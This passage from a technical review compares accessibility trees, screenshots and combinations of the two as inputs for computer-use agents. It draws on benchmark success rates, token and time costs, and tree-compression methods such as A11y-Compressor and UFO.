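The true share is probably lower, because missing descriptions tend to cluster in the same apps. A single missing label can also affect everything behind it. Fok and colleagues found that 8.8% of distinct screens could be reached only through at least one unlabelled control.

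An agent can often handle such a control by using its position, as with the alarm switches, or a screenshot. In *Caption*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025) asked seven people to compare labels for image buttons. They preferred the language model's label in 52.2% of comparisons and the human annotator's in 25.7%. The model also had information about the screen each button opened, and for some buttons only that screen made the purpose clear. An agent could likewise press an ambiguous icon and see what happens, which is reasonable for a menu but not for a button that might delete a file. Liu and colleagues' agents completed some tasks even in applications with poor trees.

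A labelled control can also mislead an agent. In *TaskAudit*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in real apps to find accessibility errors. The agents found 48 errors on 54 screens, while existing checkers found between 4 and 20. Some of the errors were labels that didn't match what the control did, which a count of missing labels cannot detect.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no association between the share of elements with descriptions and the length of demonstrations when they measured both that share and the number of elements on the app's first screen. But the demonstrators were people who could see the screen, so the result doesn't show how an agent that reads only the tree would perform. To find out, the researchers propose that benchmarks report success separately for targets with and without descriptions. Two agents with the same overall score could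 differ greatly on the undescribed targets.

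## Benchmarks that compare trees with screenshots

Benchmarks measure whether an agent completes tasks on a real or emulated device by checking the final state, such as whether a file has the right contents. Audits that count missing labels don't measure this, because an agent can often finish a task without those labels. To compare trees with screenshots, researchers keep the tasks, model, actions and step limit the same and change only whether the agent receives a linearised tree, a screenshot or both.

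Such a comparison can answer two questions:

```
effect of replacing the screenshot = success with tree - success with screenshot
effect of adding the tree          = success with both - success with screenshot
```

In a map application, a tree that lists the buttons but not the map would be a poor replacement for the screenshot but could still be a useful addition to it. In the desktop benchmarks below, agents click at pixel positions regardless of what they observe. The results therefore reflect the tree's value as a source of information, but not any benefit from semantic actions.

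### OSWorld in 2024

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for an Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. It tests agents with four kinds of input: the accessibility tree, a screenshot, both, and set-of-mark with boxes taken from the tree. Agents had at most 15 steps per task. People who did not know the software completed 72.36% of the tasks.

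From screenshots, the strongest vision models of the time, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, completed 5.26% and 5.80%. The more advanced language models completed between 2.37% and 12.24% from the tree. These ranges cover different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the observation. Two models ran in all four conditions:

| Success rate | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
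| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |

GPT-4o completed about 23 more tasks with the tree than with the screenshot, and giving it both did not increase the number further. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two inputs differed by about two tasks. *A11y-Compressor*, which presents a method for shortening trees, also reports a higher score with trees (15.6%) than with screenshots (7.0%).

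The benefit of adding the tree also depended on the kind of task. When GPT-4V received the tree along with the screenshot, its success rate on browser, email and media tasks rose from 7.58% to 24.50%. On tasks that involved several applications, it fell from 6.04% to 4.64%, a difference of one or two tasks. Knowing where the buttons are seems to have helped little when the agent also had to move information between programs.

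Despite these results, Xie and colleagues wrote that the screenshot-only setting "should be the ultimate configuration in the long run". It needs no information beyond the image and is the closest to what a person perceives. Many programs support accessibility poorly, and an agent that can only watch a computer's display from outside cannot read the tree. Trees are also long, and their end nodes alone can take tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers expected agents that work purely from vision to generalise better and perhaps, eventually, to operate in the physical world.

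### Two comparisons on Android

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of one agent on 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. The text-only version received a list of the accessibility tree's leaf nodes. The multimodal version also received the screenshot, both plain and with numbered boxes. Since neither version worked from screenshots alone, the comparison measures what the screenshot adds to the tree. The paper repeats the comparison on 62 tasks from MobileMiniWoB++, a set of small web pages that run inside an Android app.

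| Success rate | Android tasks, tree | Android tasks, tree and marked screenshot | Web tasks, tree | Web tasks, tree and marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% | 25.4% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 22.8% | 57.4% | 40.3% |

On the Android tasks, adding screenshots lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score and raised Gemini's. Neither difference is strong evidence, because scores also vary with the random seed that sets each task's details, such as the date of a calendar entry. With three different seeds, the text-only GPT-4 Turbo agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, a spread of 6.9 points, which is larger than either difference.

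Rawles and colleagues suggest that marks matter more on the web tasks because the trees there are often incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo's 8-point gain with marks is consistent with this, but Gemini lost 17 points on the same pages with the same trees, so incomplete trees can't fully explain the results.

Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, did include a screenshot-only condition. They used recorded screens from 508 tasks in 66 apps. At each screen the agent chooses an action, and the benchmark accepts any action that annotators had marked as valid, 2.95 per screen on average. It then moves on to the next recorded screen. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and everything else held constant, the observation made a large difference:

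| Observation | Valid actions | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, written like HTML | 73.64% | 27.17% |
| Tree, written as a flat list | 73.04% | 28.15% |
| Screenshot | 39.39% | 4.72% |
| Screenshot with boxes and text detected from its pixels | 69.21% | 16.14% |
| Tree and screenshot with numbered boxes | 74.66% | 32.68% |

Replacing the screenshot with a tree increased the number of completed tasks about sixfold. The use of fixed recordings probably exaggerates this gap, because an agent that taps the wrong place can't notice the mistake and try again, as it could on a live phone. Tasks average about eight steps, so small differences in accuracy at each step add up. The boxes detected from pixels came within about four points of the trees on single actions but fell 11 or 12 points short on whole tasks.

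Adding a screenshot to the tree raised GPT-4.1's score by only 4.5 points over its score with its better tree format alone. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gained more, rising from 5.91% with the tree alone to 15.94% with the tree and a plain screenshot.

### ScienceBoard's four settings

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ScienceBoard*, repeated OSWorld's four conditions on 169 tasks in scientific software, including a viewer for protein structures, a planetarium and a mapping program. The overall score is the plain average of six subject areas. Five models ran in every condition:

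| Overall score | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.10% | 1.58% | 14.45% | 4.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.12% | 10.48% | 15.79% | 11.93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.49% | 3.15% | 12.32% | 2.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.33% | 12.94% | 11.74% | 6.36% |
| InternVL3-78B | 1.11% | 2.69% | 3.20% | 2.18% |

InternVL3's screenshot score here is the average of its six subject scores. The paper lists 5.46%, apparently because two neighbouring rows have their totals swapped.

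Four of the five models did best when given both the tree and the screenshot. Adding the screenshot to the tree doubled GPT-4o's score, although it had not helped GPT-4o in OSWorld. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL, scored three times as high from screenshots as from trees, and adding the tree to the screenshot did not help it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its training for graphical interfaces.

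Newer models still benefited from the tree. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 9.20% from screenshots alone and 24.20% with the tree added, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 8.33% to 16.98%. Most of GPT-5's gain came from algebra, where it rose from 6.45% to 41.93%, and biochemistry, where it rose from 24.14% to 62.07%. Agents can do many of the tasks in these two subjects by typing commands into the program. In astronomy, where the agent must navigate a dense star chart, GPT-5 gained only three percentage points.

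### Screenshots alone in late 2026

*OS-Omni*, from November 2026, shows how far screenshot-only agents have come since OSWorld. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. People take about 201 seconds on average to complete a task, compared with a median of 112 seconds in OSWorld. Every published agent result comes from screenshots alone:

| Platform | Best agent | Success rate | People |
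|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 74.6% |
| Web | GPT-6-Astra | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| Android | Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Desktop with phone | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Windows | GPT-6-Astra | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| Mac | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| iPhone | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.7% | 75.2% |

The people in the study had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before, so their scores are not an upper limit. Even so, the Linux result supports much of what Xie and colleagues predicted, since an agent can now complete 46 of 48 long desktop tasks without an accessibility tree.

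Besides the uniform format of screenshots, Shen and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the tree out of their main tests. Accessibility data can be incomplete or unavailable, depending on the platform and application, and recent agents increasingly work from images alone. The researchers reserve the tree for diagnosis and separate experiments. Their benchmark can run agents with the tree alone or with the tree and screenshot together, but the paper reports no results for either. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a Linux desktop, supplies both in its main experiments to make grounding more precise and interaction more robust, though it also supports screenshot-only agents.

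High scores from screenshots show that screenshots are enough for those tasks, but no agent attempted the same tasks with a tree, so the results don't show whether one would add anything. On Linux, a tree could raise the best agent's score by at most two tasks, although it might still save steps. There is much more room for improvement on the Mac, where the best agent failed 22 of the 48 tasks, and on the iPhone, where it failed 28.

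The low iPhone and Mac scores don't show that a tree would help, either. Agents received the same kind of observation on Linux, so something besides the missing tree must explain the difference between platforms. The applications may be one reason, since the researchers wrote the software for only 2 of the 48 Linux tasks, compared with 27 on the iPhone and 27 on the Mac, although agents did well on the web tasks, which all use such software. The controls also differ, because an iPhone agent has to issue touch commands in a special format and handle picker wheels and on-screen keyboards.

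These failures suggest that a tree would solve only part of the problem. Shen and colleagues describe agents that click a neighbouring control, forget information they copied, fail to save their work, or act before a dialog has loaded. Exact bounds would help with misplaced clicks, and a list of open windows might reveal an unexpected dialog. But neither would have stopped the agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. The paper does not report how many failures were of each kind, so the share that a tree might prevent is unknown.

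### Adding a tree to 2026 models

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what the tree adds for more recent models. The benchmark covers professional engineering software, such as programs for designing machine parts and circuit boards. Agents that work through the graphical interface normally receive only screenshots, but a separate experiment on 100 graphical tasks added an accessibility tree to each screenshot and compared the scores of three models from around mid-2026.

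Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 improved, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got worse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed, going from 29.8 to 29.1 points out of 100. All three needed fewer turns per task, but their API costs rose by 51% to 148%.

Gao and colleagues explain that the tree helps an agent find the program's controls, but the difficult decisions are about the design: which solid body to select, where to place a feature and which way it should face. One run failed because the agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part, a mistake that knowing the names and positions of toolbar buttons would not have prevented.

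The software is an unfavourable test for trees because much of the work takes place in a drawing area. The result could be different for office software or settings screens, where most of what matters is a labelled control. Neither *EngiWorld* nor *OS-Omni* reports a tree-only result, so they don't show how the newest models would perform if the tree replaced the screenshot.

### Visual grounding

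Trees had an early advantage partly because models struggled to click accurately. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote a correct plan and then missed the button. A tree supplies the button's coordinates, so an agent that reads it doesn't have to estimate them from a screenshot.

An experiment in *ScienceBoard* shows how much grounding alone can matter. GPT-4o planned each step from a screenshot, and a separate model found the position to click. The researchers ran this test on four of the six subjects:

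| GPT-4o as planner | Average over four subjects |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, GPT-4o finds the position | 0.81% |
| Screenshot, GUI-Actor-7B finds the position | 20.44% |
| Screenshot and tree, GPT-4o finds the position | 16.62% |

The last figure is GPT-4o's average score on those four subjects in the main results. GPT-4o did better with screenshots and a small model trained to locate interface elements than it did with both observations and no such model. Similarly, in *MobiBench*, adding boxes and text detected from the screenshot raised GPT-4.1's score from 4.72% to 16.14%, even though the screenshot already contained that information.

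Comparisons from 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how much a tree would help a model that clicks accurately. But some recent models still struggle with graphical interfaces. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on *EngiWorld*'s command-line tasks but completed only 3 of 148 graphical ones. In *OS-Omni* it completed 62.5% of the Linux tasks from screenshots, so how much it struggles depends on the software.

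### Screen resolution

Shrinking a screenshot makes small controls harder to read but leaves the text of a tree unchanged. The "Send" button described earlier, 80 by 32 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, would measure about 32 by 13 pixels if the screenshot were shrunk to 40% of its width and height. The agent may also have to convert coordinates, as on a high-resolution Mac. In *OSWorld*'s tests with smaller images, for example, the model still had to give positions on the full-size screen.

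A failure could therefore result from poor vision or from a wrong conversion. Xie and colleagues found that success from screenshots rose with resolution, but they tested only about 37 tasks, a tenth of the total. At GPT-4V's overall success rate of 5.26%, that would mean about two successes at full size. With set-of-mark, which needs no conversion, reducing the image to 40% improved the score.

*EngiWorld* found that all three models scored highest with screenshots at the full 1,920 by 1,080. At 60% of that width and height, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its score, but Kimi K3 lost much more. Comparing the tree with small screenshots could therefore make the tree look more valuable for Kimi K3 than it would be at full resolution.

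### How the tree is written out

The tree condition also tests the program that flattens the tree. OSWorld's raw trees can run to millions of tokens. Its program drops elements based on their type, visibility and content. For each remaining element, it keeps the same five fields as the earlier desktop row for "Send" and omits the element's state.

After this filtering, about 90% of single observations fit within 6,000 tokens. But the prompt also included recent observations, and the program cut the oldest text when the total exceeded a model's limit. Models with short limits may therefore have worked from less history in the tree condition, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tree.

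*AndroidWorld*'s list of end nodes leaves out containers, such as the row that connects an alarm's time to its switch. *MobiBench* compared an HTML-style format that keeps containers with a list format that drops them, and the scores differed by only about one point for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The choice between reasonable formats may therefore matter less than which elements and fields to keep, though *MobiBench* did not vary those separately.

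### Which applications the benchmarks use

A benchmark can favour trees through its choice of software. Sun and colleagues selected scientific programs partly because they worked with accessibility trees, and modified and recompiled some of them to make their interface elements accessible. GPT-5's 15-point gain from the tree was therefore measured on software whose trees might be better than those of other programs.

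*AndroidWorld* uses open-source apps and Android's built-in ones because they need no accounts and researchers can reset them easily. These apps also tend to have simpler screens. Im and colleagues counted an average of 28 interface elements per screen in *AndroidWorld* tasks, compared with 35 to 42 in tasks from three other collections. Simple screens produce short trees that a language model can read easily, but their screenshots are also easier to interpret, so it is unclear whether this simplicity favors trees or screenshots.

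Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose separating targets with labels from targets without them, but none of these results does so. A tree's average benefit could therefore combine a large gain in well-labelled applications with no gain, or a loss, in poorly labelled ones. *OS-Omni* would have a related problem if researchers ran it with trees, because some of its tasks use applications made by its creators, and the tree's value in those tasks would depend on how carefully the creators had labelled the buttons.

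## Measurements of tokens and time

Researchers often choose accessibility trees partly because they expect them to lower the cost of running an agent, which success rates don't measure. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) gives lower cost as one of its reasons for using trees. *Sema* (2026), a design for sending a screen's contents to a remote model, gives a tree's size as about 2 to 5 kilobytes per screen and counts no computing time for producing it, because the operating system already maintains it. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 500 to 1,250 tokens. Trees from desktop software are often several times larger, and an agent may wait many seconds for one.

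### Tokens per step

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aguvis*, presented an agent that works only from screenshots. According to Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of ways to make agents cheaper and faster, Aguvis used 1,196 input tokens per step, while agents that read text used roughly 4,000 to 6,000. The survey gives the saving as 70%, which matches the lower end of that range. At the upper end it would be 80%:

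1 − 1,196 / 4,000 ≈ 70%  
1 − 1,196 / 6,000 ≈ 80%

The number of tokens in a screenshot depends on its size. Many vision models divide an image into squares and turn each square into one token. With squares of 28 by 28 pixels, a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels comes to exactly the Aguvis figure:

(1,280 / 28) × (720 / 28) ≈ 46 × 26 = 1,196

At the same rate, a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot would take 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. That is still less than 4,000, but the saving falls from 70% to 33%. *AQuaUI* (2026) compresses screenshots by dividing the image into blocks that follow the layout and keeping one token per block.

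The reputation of accessibility trees for using few tokens probably comes partly from comparisons with HTML. *It's a TRAP!* ruled out full HTML because it uses far more tokens than either a tree or a screenshot, and Bai and colleagues cite web pages whose raw DOM reaches 800,000 tokens.

### A 50-step task

The cost of a whole task also depends on how many old observations the model reads again at each step. Suppose that an agent takes 50 steps, that every observation has the size given above, and that text and image tokens cost the same. Leaving out the instructions and the model's own output, the totals are:

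| What the model reads at each step | Observations read in total | Text agent | Screenshot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 50 | 200,000 to 300,000 tokens | 59,800 tokens |
| Current and three previous | 194 | 776,000 to 1,164,000 | 232,024 |
| Current and all previous | 1,275 | 5.1 to 7.65 million | 1.52 million |

In the last row, the model reads one observation at step 1 and 50 at step 50, for a total of 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 observation readings. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) measured this growth in GTA1, a screenshot-only agent that makes several planning calls per step. Its runs cost an average of $2.43 per task.

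*Prefix caching* reduces the cost of a long history. If a prompt starts with the same text as the previous one, the model's server can reuse its earlier work, and many providers charge less for the repeated part. Suppose the discount is 90%. With full history, 50 observations are new and 1,225 are repeats, so the bill equals that for:

50 + 0.1 × 1,225 = 172.5 observations

That is slightly less than the 194 for a window of four observations. Such a window gains little from caching, because dropping the oldest observation changes the text near the start of the prompt.

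The text agent costs 3.3 to 5 times as much as the screenshot agent when both keep the same history, with or without caching. The gap can close when the text agent keeps less history. A text agent that reads only the current tree uses 200,000 to 300,000 tokens, about as many as a screenshot agent that reads the current image and three earlier ones.

However, keeping less history can increase total token use. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents can split into parallel parts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 1.64 million tokens with its default of ten screenshots in memory. With fewer screenshots it used 1.76 million, because it needed more steps to work out where it was in the task. A fair comparison of trees and screenshots therefore has to count tokens over the whole task.

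### The time needed to build a tree

Abhyankar and colleagues also tested how the observation affects running time. They gave Agent S2, an agent that can use screenshots, trees and set-of-mark, one OSWorld task in each of nine applications, and cut the tree off at 10,000 tokens. Generating a tree took between 3 and 26 seconds. The LibreOffice programs were much slower than the others because their windows contain more elements, some of them hidden. If an agent builds a new tree at each of 50 steps, the waiting time is:

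50 × 3 s = 150 s, or 2.5 minutes  
50 × 26 s = 1,300 s, or about 22 minutes

In a larger test on 39 tasks, taking screenshots accounted for less than 2% of Agent S2's running time. Most of the time went to language model calls for planning and reviewing earlier steps. One 50-step task lasted more than 40 minutes. Faster models would shorten those calls but not the time needed to build an accessibility tree.

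These measurements come from Linux, where a program collects the tree through AT-SPI. They may not apply to Windows, where a cache request can fetch many elements in one call.

Android shows a similar delay. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), which presents an agent that revises its own written instructions after failures, compares four phone tasks with and without accessibility trees:

| Task | Tokens with tree | Tokens without | Time with tree | Time without |
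|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a meeting | 67,200 | 71,100 | 437 s | 288 s |
| Post on Mastodon | 79,800 | 79,400 | 476 s | 358 s |
| Set an alarm | 189,100 | 186,000 | 526 s | 405 s |
| Schedule lunch by text message | 800,000 | 820,100 | 1,277 s | 1,125 s |

In a small sample of four tasks, the accessibility tree added about two to two and a half minutes to every task. It hardly changed the number of tokens, whereas in engineering software, adding trees raised API costs by half or more.

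A slow observation could still save time if it led to fewer steps. Abhyankar and colleagues counted the steps in their nine tasks, listed here from the largest increase with the tree to the largest saving:

| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and set-of-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
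| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| VLC (media player) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chrome | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 49 | 17 | 12 |

Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five applications and reduced it in three. In GIMP it saved 32 steps, but in all three LibreOffice programs the agent reached its 50-step limit. With only one task per application, a single unlucky run could account for any of these differences. The table also doesn't show which tasks succeeded, so a low step count may mean the agent gave up early.

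The 10,000-token cutoff may have contributed to the trouble in Calc, the spreadsheet program. Another study of OSWorld, described below, found that Calc's trees average about 30,000 tokens. If the trees in this test were similar, the agent received only about a third of a typical tree.

### Filtering and choosing lines

The simplest way to shorten a tree is to cut the text at a fixed length, as Cao and colleagues do, but this removes whatever comes last. Filtering is more selective. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, can restrict the tree to the part of the page in view. *WebCanvas* (2024), which tests agents on live websites, selects elements by type, visibility, content and whether the user can operate them.

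A small model needs stricter limits. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a Windows agent that receives no image of the screen and whose model can read only 2,048 tokens at once. Accessibility trees with 100 elements exceeded this limit 58% of the time, which suggests each element takes roughly 20 tokens. The agent's program therefore keeps at most 45 elements and lists interactive controls first. Each line contains the control's type, name and state but no position, because the model names its target and the program finds it.

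Fixed rules like these ignore the user's request. Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025), in *LineRetriever*, had a small language model choose what to keep. Their method works like this:

1. A program numbers every line of the tree.
2. The small model reads the lines, the user's goal and optionally the agent's earlier actions.
3. It returns the ranges of lines that the agent is likely to need for its next decisions.
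4. The program deletes the other lines or, in a second version, keeps some information about their place in the hierarchy.

Kerboua and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4.1 mini as the small model. WorkArena contains routine office tasks in a web application:

| Observation | WorkArena success | Tree shortened by | WebArena success | Tree shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
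| Tree, cut only if too long | 52.7% | 0% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Chosen lines only | 44.8% | 61% | 24.9% | 73% |
| Chosen lines with structure | 49.1% | 30% | 30.2% | 24% |

Deleting most of the tree lowered the agent's score by seven or eight percentage points on both benchmarks. Keeping the structure recovered more than half of that loss but gave up much of the reduction in length. On a third benchmark, which scores single steps, the shortest version scored no lower than the full tree, though it was 72% shorter. The researchers suggest that heavily pruned trees are unfamiliar to the model and no longer show how elements belong together. Cutting WorkArena trees off at 10,000 tokens also gave a score of 49.1% without an extra model, but it shortened them by only 16%.

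The small model has to read the whole tree, so these percentages overstate the saving. If it reads 10,000 tokens to select 3,000 for the agent, the two models together read 13,000. The method saves money only if the small model is much cheaper per token. Bai and colleagues criticise agent research for often omitting such costs.

### How A11y-Compressor rewrites a tree

Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, use fixed rules to shorten and reorganise the tree, so their method needs no second model. Suppose a user presses "Send" on an email without a subject, and a dialog asks for confirmation. The linearised tree, with invented numbers, might contain these rows:

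```
tag,          name,                     position,     size
push-button,  Send,                     (1180, 640),  (80, 32)
static,       Send,                     (1200, 646),  (40, 20)
label,        Send without a subject?,  (800, 500),   (320, 24)
push-button,  Cancel,                   (840, 560),   (100, 32)
push-button,  OK,                       (980, 560),   (100, 32)
```

Nothing in these rows shows that the dialog blocks the "Send" button behind it. After compression, the same elements would look roughly like this:

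```
MODAL:
  [label] "Send without a subject?" @ (960, 512)
  [push-button] "Cancel" @ (890, 576)
  [push-button] "OK" @ (1030, 576)
CONTENT:
  [push-button] "Send" @ (1220, 656)
```

To separate dialogs from the background, the program compares the tree with the one from the previous step. It matches elements that have the same content and have moved no more than 25 pixels, after allowing for scrolling. If enough of the old elements remain, the program treats the screen as the same and any new elements as a possible dialog. It then calculates a score. Menus, dialog elements and buttons with names such as "OK" and "Cancel" raise the score, while labels and images lower it.

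This comparison cannot work on the first screen or after the page changes. In those cases, the program looks for groups of words such as "cookie", "accept" and "privacy", and for wide strips near the top or bottom edge, where consent banners usually appear.

The tree lists "Send" twice, once as a button and once as the text on it. The program merges two elements if their centres are within 20 pixels of each other and their names match or one contains the other. It keeps the one a user can operate, here the button. It also removes desktop elements behind the application and shortens long paragraphs. If a paragraph contains a word from the user's request, the program keeps 50 characters on either side of that word. Otherwise it keeps the first 100 characters, so an agent could miss a relevant passage that uses different words.

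Converting each row's position and size to a centre point, such as (1220, 656) for "Send", saves tokens and removes arithmetic the model would otherwise have to do. It also prevents the model from clicking the top left corner, which can miss a button with rounded edges.

The program sorts elements from top to bottom and left to right, identifies the application, and assigns each element to a region such as a toolbar, a folder list or the main content. In a spreadsheet, it keeps only the headers, the cells with values and the cells mentioned in the request, and arranges them by row and column.

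### The test on OSWorld

Takeshita and colleagues tested their method on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware. Each agent had 15 steps per attempt and two attempts per task, and one success was enough:

| Observation | Success rate | Tasks completed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 25 | Not measured |
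| Linearised tree | 15.6% | 56 | 8,758 |
| LineRetriever | 15.1% | 54 | 3,096 |
| Compressed tree | 20.7% | 74 | 1,910 |

The compressed tree used 22% of the linearised tree's tokens and led to 18 more completed tasks. The two-attempt rule makes all four scores higher than they would be for a single run. An agent that completes a task half the time passes it 75% of the time under this rule. OSWorld's original scores, such as GPT-4o's 11.36% with the tree, are not directly comparable with these.

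LineRetriever did no better than the plain tree here, although the researchers had to adapt it from web pages to desktop software and used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the lines. In one flight-booking task, the chosen lines left out a privacy dialog. The agent clicked on the page behind it without effect, then tried the keyboard and accidentally reloaded the page, which closed the dialog. With the plain tree, the agent also clicked behind the dialog, and with the screenshot it recognised the dialog but missed the buttons. The agent completed the dialog as intended only with the compressed tree.

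No single stage explains the improvement. Removing redundancy alone gave 15.6%, the same as the plain tree, while separating dialogs alone and grouping by region alone each gave 13.4%. The stages may work only in combination, but some of these differences amount to eight tasks and could be due to chance.

The rules also fit the test unusually well, because the researchers designed them from 145 screens in the same nine kinds of software, though not from the test tasks themselves. In Thunderbird, for instance, the program treats anything between 115 and 400 pixels from the left edge as part of the folder list. If a user widened that panel, the program would put some folders in the wrong region. The researchers did not test other applications or phones, which would probably need new rules. The gain in success may also be smaller for the leading agents of late 2026, which click much more accurately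 from screenshots than this model did.

### When a tree is cheap

The average of 8,758 tokens hides large differences between applications:

| Application | Linearised tree | LineRetriever | Compressed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 820 | 381 | 536 |
| VLC | 1,609 | 869 | 791 |
| Thunderbird | 3,040 | 1,709 | 2,045 |
| GIMP | 3,352 | 1,142 | 1,110 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 4,110 | 2,339 | 2,321 |
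| Chrome | 5,538 | 2,060 | 1,741 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 5,585 | 1,634 | 1,859 |
| VS Code | 7,228 | 2,790 | 2,767 |
| Several applications | 8,607 | 3,488 | 1,709 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 30,181 | 9,115 | 3,438 |

Calc accounts for 13% of the tasks but 44% of the tokens in the linearised trees. Without Calc, the average falls to about 5,600 tokens, within the range that Bai and colleagues give for text agents. A spreadsheet uses many tokens because each cell can be a separate element, even if it is empty. A code editor combines file lists, tabs, menus and long passages of text.

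If a full-size screenshot takes about 2,700 tokens, as estimated above, the plain tree takes fewer tokens only for the operating system and VLC. The compressed tree takes fewer in eight of the ten rows, about the same number in VS Code and more in Calc. Compared with a smaller screenshot of 1,196 tokens, the compressed tree takes fewer tokens only for the operating system, VLC and GIMP.

The tree's advantage in tokens is clearer on phones. Im and colleagues found 28 to 42 elements on typical Android screens. At 20 tokens per element, a tree of that size takes 560 to 840 tokens, while a screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels would take about 3,350 at the rate used above. This may be why adding trees made so little difference to the token counts in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse*.

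An agent's program could choose the cheaper observation at each step by counting the tree's tokens before sending it to the model. This would lower the bill for a spreadsheet but not the delay, because the program has to build the tree before it can count them.

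## Tests of agents that combine both channels

Because so many elements have no description in the accessibility tree, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that agents use pixel-based recognition alongside the tree rather than in place of it. Some agents draw the tree's bounding boxes on the screenshot, some merge the tree with controls that a vision model detects, and some use the tree first and turn to the image where the tree fails. Most of these systems also change how the agent acts or checks its work, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show that the extra input helped.

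### Marks drawn from the tree

*UFO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented an early Windows agent that uses set-of-mark. The agent collects a window's controls through UI Automation and marks those of ten common types, such as buttons and text fields, on a screenshot. GPT-4V receives the marked screenshot, a clean copy, and the previous screenshot with the last target outlined in red, along with a list of the controls' names and types. If the marks hide too much of the window, the model can request a new screenshot with fewer of them.

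UFO completed 43 of 50 requests (86%), most of which involved only one of the nine applications tested. GPT-4 completed 42%, but it couldn't see the screen, and a person carried out its written instructions. The researchers ran each request three times and kept the best run. The test therefore shows that UFO could handle everyday requests, but it doesn't measure how much the marks helped. UFO did worst in Adobe Acrobat, where it completed three of five requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to control types that UI Automation did not support. Such a control might be visible in the screenshot, but it had no number for the model to choose.

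Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Windows AgentArena*, did vary the source of the marks. Their benchmark has 154 tasks, and their agent, Navi, receives a marked screenshot. In some versions the marks come only from programs that analyse the pixels. One of these is OmniParser, a model that finds text, icons and images in a screenshot and writes a short caption for each icon. Other versions add boxes from UI Automation:

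| Source of marks | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source detectors | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Open-source detectors and UI Automation | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Proprietary detectors | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Proprietary detectors and UI Automation | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| OmniParser | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| OmniParser and UI Automation | 19.5% | 8.6% |

Adding UI Automation helped in five of these six comparisons and lowered the score by about one task in the other. The largest gain was about 11 tasks, for GPT-4V with OmniParser. The benchmark has no result for UI Automation alone, so it doesn't measure what pixel detection adds to UI Automation.

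The model can choose the wrong box even when the boxes are accurate. Bonatti and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent wrote that it would move to the colour red and then chose number 59, which was yellow.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, a GPT-5.4 agent that combines trees, screenshots and code (described below) scored 80.86% on 111 of the benchmark's tasks.

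### Merging two lists of controls

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UFO²*, the successor to UFO, addressed the problem of controls that never receive a number. When they reviewed the failures of a version that read only UI Automation, they attributed more than 62% of those on Windows Agent Arena to controls the agent could not detect. UFO2 therefore builds its list of controls from two sources:

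1. It asks UI Automation for the visible, enabled controls in the window.
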